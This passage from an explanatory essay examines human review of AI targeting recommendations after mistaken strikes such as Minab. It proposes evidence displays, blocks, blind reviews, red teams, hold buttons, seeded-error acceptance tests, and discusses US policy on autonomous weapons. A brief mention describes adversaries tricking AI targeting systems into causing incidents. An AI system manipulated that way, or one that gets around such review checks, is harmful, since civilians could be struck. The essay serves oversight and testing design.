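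For a stored target, the most useful evidence to show on the screen may be the source of the label, the date of the newest picture, and separate dates for when someone last confirmed what the building was for and when someone last confirmed that it was standing. The system can then use these dates when it applies the cost threshold. If 3 percent of sites change use each year, the invented rate used earlier, the probability that a label is still correct falls below 99 percent after four months, even if the label was certain when written (0.97^0.33 = 0.99). Only changes from military to civilian use matter here, but even at a tenth of that rate, the probability would fall below 99 percent in a little over three years, and the label on the Minab school was more than ten years old.

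The display should also put conflicting records side by side. A reviewer who saw the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school next to the words "military site" would have had a specific reason to look at a picture. But that note was reportedly in an unconnected system, and a display can't show a conflict with a record it can't access.

The screen should show missing evidence separately. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* distinguishes *vacuity*, an absence of evidence, from *dissonance*, evidence that conflicts. Either can produce a score of 50 percent, but a reviewer needs to know whether to look at the site again because evidence is missing or work out which record is wrong because the evidence conflicts. "No civilians seen" means little unless the reviewer also knows that the camera watched for two minutes and could not see behind the wall. For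 medical records with gaps, *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) describes a method that includes filling in the missing data in 21 ways and keeping every label that results from any of them. A target classifier could do the same for a hidden courtyard, though it would produce larger sets of possible labels.

### Warnings and blocks

A reviewer in a hurry can ignore all of this. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes two ways hospital software can respond to a dangerous order. A *soft stop* shows a warning that the doctor only has to acknowledge. A *hard stop* blocks the order, in some cases only until the doctor takes a required step, such as consulting a pharmacist. The review links drug alerts to a 22 percent fall in prescription errors, but according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician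 Order Entry*, doctors have been overriding a growing share of alerts. Commanders reportedly also overrode the warnings before Minab.

That is a good argument for blocking planned strikes on fixed sites when the label has expired or another record contradicts it. But blocks also delay attacks on real targets, and if they stop too many sound strikes, staff will look for ways around them or press for their removal. They suit a building better than a man firing at a patrol, where waiting for fresh evidence could get someone killed.

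A block's value depends on the evidence required to lift it. The person lifting it should have to record what the site is used for now and name a dated source other than the old entry. A second signature shouldn't be enough, nor should a new picture used only to confirm that the building is still there.

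## Designing and testing the human review

People who approve strikes are more likely to notice a wrong label if they look at the site before they know the label. Radiologists in much of Europe screen for breast cancer in roughly this way. Two of them read each woman's images separately, and if they disagree, a third reader or a discussion settles the matter.

In targeting, an analyst would get the coordinates and a recent picture and write down what the site appears to be. The system would show the stored label only after that. If the analyst wrote "school" and the stored label was "naval base", the target would go to a third person.

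Experiments suggest that it helps somewhat to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose substitute ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got advice and an explanation straight away, though they still followed it too often. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

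Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may simply make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with an AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. This stubbornness matters less if a disagreement only triggers a third reading. It is more serious when people give in to wrong advice. The West Point cadets described earlier also answered first, and wrong advice still changed their answer about one time in twelve. The system should therefore keep the analyst's first answer and pass on the disagreement even if the analyst changes their mind after seeing the label.

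The main drawback is the labour required. Suppose that blind readers recognise 80 percent of real military sites (an invented figure). Of 1,000 such sites, 200 would then need a third reading. At half an hour per reading, the blind readings would take 500 hours and the third readings another 100.

### Different evidence and an opposing case

Hiding the label from reviewers doesn't help if their information is out of date. Albergotti reports that, at Minab, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones.

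At least one reviewer should work from a source that the target's developers did not use, such as a newer picture, a public map or a list of aid organisations' offices. A civilian harm specialist would suit this role, but according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, none reviewed the Minab site before the strike. This check requires access to recent pictures and time to study them. It works much better for institutions than for homes, since no public record would have shown that three families were sheltering in a house in East Mosul.

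A red team can do more when the suspected target is a home, because it can challenge the reasoning as well as the record. Its members would have to make the best case that the target is civilian. In Kabul, they would have asked how many harmless drivers carry jugs and drop off passengers. For the Tabqa "weapons factory", they would have started with the bakery mentioned in its file.

There is little direct evidence on how many wrong strikes a red team would prevent, and research on group discussion gives some reason for caution. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. A red team told only to "challenge assumptions" may therefore produce predictable objections that reviewers ignore. A better instruction would require specific findings, such as the last date on which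 anyone saw military activity at the site and the best innocent explanation for each clue. Doing this for every target would take many people, so a force might reserve it for homes, vehicles and other targets identified mainly by how people behaved.

### Time to look and authority to stop

A minimum review time would rule out approvals like the 20-second ones that Israeli officers described. But the Kabul team had eight hours and the planners of the Tabqa strikes had months, so a minimum time is not enough. The system could also block approval until the reviewer has opened a dated picture and recorded what it shows. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would occupy about 42 people for a 12-hour shift. A force without that many reviewers would have to strike fewer targets on the first day of a war. A fixed minimum could be deadly for troops already under fire, so it suits only planned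 strikes.

Reviewers who find something wrong also need a way to stop the strike. At Uruzgan, the screeners could not reach the ground controller, and at Sangin the pilot never learned that an analyst disagreed about the direction of fire. An analyst watching the video could have a "hold" button that alerts the pilot, the controller and the commander at once. The hold would last until the commander heard and answered the objection. The commander could still overrule a mistaken analyst, but nobody in between could soften or omit the objection.

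A permanent veto would be harder to justify, because analysts make mistakes too. The Uruzgan screeners reported no women, and the Sangin analyst withdrew his statement that the men were friendly. A short hold would have done almost no harm at Uruzgan, where the vehicles were 12 km away and leaving. At Sangin it would have delayed help to Marines in a firefight, though eight minutes passed between the first sighting and the permission to fire. The analysts there had learned not to interrupt when American troops were in danger, so they would have needed training to use a hold button and assurance that a mistaken hold would not end their careers.

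### Seeded errors

None of these procedures shows what share of wrong labels it catches, because the ones it misses usually stay hidden. Airport security has a partial solution in software called *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the system records whether the screener caught it.

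The inserted images measure detection and give screeners more practice at finding threats, which are otherwise extremely rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people miss rare targets, reported experimental support for such practice in 2007. After short periods with many targets and full feedback, people kept up a better standard when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

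For target review, testers could relabel a known school as a "headquarters" and put it among the real candidates. They would have to make sure that no fake target could reach a weapon, for example by having the planning software block its coordinates whatever the reviewers decide. Running the whole test on a copy of the system would be safer.

The results can then serve as an acceptance test. If reviewers catch each seeded error with probability *c*, they catch all *n* with probability *c*^*n*. A team with a catch rate of 95 percent or lower would therefore have at most a 0.95^59 chance, just under 5 percent, of catching all of 59 seeded errors. If a team does catch all 59, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its catch rate is at least 95 percent. Setting a higher standard or allowing a single miss requires many more seeded errors.

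| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if none is missed | Seeded errors needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test is strict enough that a team that catches 99 percent of errors would catch all 59 only about 55 percent of the time (0.99^59). If testers respond by allowing retries, a team that catches exactly 95 percent would have an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Testers should therefore set the number of attempts and permitted misses beforehand.

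Reviewers could also pass by rejecting everything, so the test needs confirmed military sites and a limit on how many of them reviewers may reject.

The visual search experiments described earlier found that people miss less of what they are looking for when it is common, so a one-day test with many seeded errors could overstate a team's usual catch rate. Seeding one error per hundred targets would be more realistic, but 59 errors would then require 5,900 targets, or about 17 days at the average pace of the Iran campaign. If seeding stops after the team passes, its catch rate may fall again.

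Above all, seeded errors have to resemble real ones. In 2015 ABC News reported a leaked finding that undercover testers had got mock explosives or weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, a screener patted down a tester and missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back, a failure that could not have been detected by inserting images into X-rays of bags.

If all 59 seeded errors are schools with football pitches, the result applies only to such schools. Testers would need separate sets for houses, vehicles and people. They could use past mistakes, but the known ones are probably easier to catch than the rest, because somebody eventually noticed them, often at the insistence of witnesses or reporters. Testers could add former bases in their own country that are now schools or housing estates. It is easy to verify what those sites are now, but they may look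 quite different from a converted base in Iran.

### Software as the second checker

After Minab, the military turned to software for some of this checking. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's account of Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Palantir's new functions are supposed to flag "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed", in wording Erfan quotes.

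Whether they can do so depends mainly on what Maven compares. If it rereads the same database entry, it will find the same naval base. The military has added more open-source information to the targeting process. This is the most promising of the reported changes because a public map or a school's website could contradict the entry. But Maven's check has to include that information, and someone has to act on the result. Maven can't correct the authoritative databases or remove a target by itself. If it flags a school and nobody updates the entry, the correction could get lost, as the analyst's note did in 2019.

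A second model could also share the first one's blind spots, even with new data. The published accounts of the changes do not include how many wrong labels Maven now catches or how many valid targets it flags. The second figure matters because people who see too many false warnings start to dismiss them. Both would be fairly easy to measure, since software doesn't tire and testers can run it on thousands of altered entries in a copy of the database. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon has also announced an initiative on *agentic* AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks. Such software could search several sources for each target, and it could be tested the same way.

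An unreleased Pentagon report obtained by The Intercept describes a prototype assistant that helps staff analyse data on the civilians in an area. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed it on AskSage, an AI platform the Army uses. The only performance figure that has come out is for speed. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. Several more Army units have asked for it.

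The Intercept's article gives no accuracy figure, so the fast assessment may have been as good as the slow one or may have left out an important building. The exercise could have tested this by planting an occupied school in one of several data sources and counting how often the assistant and the ordinary staff found it. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection", but that is an opinion about a different product.

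The assistant also depends on data that the Pentagon has stopped organising. According to the same report, work on a standard repository of civilian harm information stalled when the department ended the project. If the assistant does save nine hours and 42 minutes, the centre's nine remaining staff could use the time to check its sources, but a command could equally use the time to approve more targets.

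### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the January 2023 revision was the first major update since the directive was issued in 2012. President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite it within 90 days, so a new version could change any of what follows.

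The 2023 text does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each target. Operators need training in the system's limits and a display they can readily understand. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't stay within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or request operator input. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

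The directive's most relevant exclusion is for systems that are not weapon systems. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so it appears to be excluded. A covered weapon has to be tested again when its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. If the directive had applied to Maven, at least some of the dozens of changes after Minab would probably have required retesting.

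A Pentagon official told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That claim about practice goes further than the directive, which also allows weapons that need no human intervention once activated. It also doesn't address the problem at Minab, because a person probably did approve that strike.

In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons, and whether the group developing autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident to turn host countries against American bases. Seeded errors drawn from honest mistakes would not test for this kind of deception, so testers would also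 need people trying to fool the system.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the human judgment requirement into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. Both would make realistic seeded errors much easier to produce. But the office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the bill's passage was uncertain in July. A House version would require guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). That wording would clearly cover Maven.

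Liang presents the Senate text as giving "appropriate levels of human judgment" a clearer meaning, whereas NOTUS reports that the text doesn't define what that judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the text lists what a system must allow, such as supervision and intervention, but neither account mentions a requirement for what evidence a reviewer must examine or what share of errors the review must catch.

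Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of updating the directive in 2022 and later co-wrote the aircraft experiment on automation bias, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the rewrite. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid a missile that misses or hits their own troops. They have less incentive to prevent a recommendation that sends an accurate missile to the wrong building, because they may never find out.

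### Whether review can be enough

Some object that strict review would let real threats escape. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 90 real targets and 198 harmless vehicles. The table compares three hypothetical review standards.

| Review | False flags stopped | Real targets passed | Wrong approvals | Right approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 100% | 99 | 90 |
| Strict | 95% | 90% | 10 | 81 |
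| Very strict | 99% | 60% | 2 | 54 |

Going from loose to strict review prevents 89 wrong approvals and loses nine real targets. Making review even stricter prevents only eight more and loses another 27. Some of those 27 might go on to kill people, so the objection becomes stronger as review gets stricter. It is weakest where review is loose, as it seems to have been in several of the strikes described above. A wrong strike can also let a threat escape. In Kabul, the drones tracked Ahmadi's car for eight hours, and the next day someone fired rockets at the airport from another vehicle.

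Others hold that no review is good enough for some uses. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

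The American government does not support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that states taking part in UN talks in Geneva remained sharply divided in March 2026. Forty-two of them had backed "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Australia had not, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Cove also notes that Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's refers to judgment and care. None of these standards specifies how many mistakes the human has to catch.

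Part of the case for a ban is ethical. If it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, it is still wrong at a catch rate of 99.9 percent, and no acceptance test can resolve that objection. The case also rests partly on what a reviewer can find out. A building's use leaves traces such as a gate, a playground or a website. A man's status as a fighter may leave no traces a reviewer can see, and it can change the moment he surrenders or is wounded. If reviewers have no information that distinguishes fighters from civilians the software has mistaken for them, adding reviewers won't help, because they can stop wrong strikes only by also rejecting real targets.

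The Red Cross's proposed prohibition would not have prevented the strike on Minab or the approvals that Lavender's users described, because people made the final decision in both. Nor would it prevent mistakes that people make without a classifier, as at Uruzgan. A narrower rule would cover some of these cases by barring armed forces from using a classifier to nominate a given kind of target until their reviewers had passed a realistic seeded test on that kind. Reviewers might well pass the test for airfields. To test them on men picked out by their phone records, testers would first need a reliable way to tell which of the men were civilians, and reviewers should already be using any such method.
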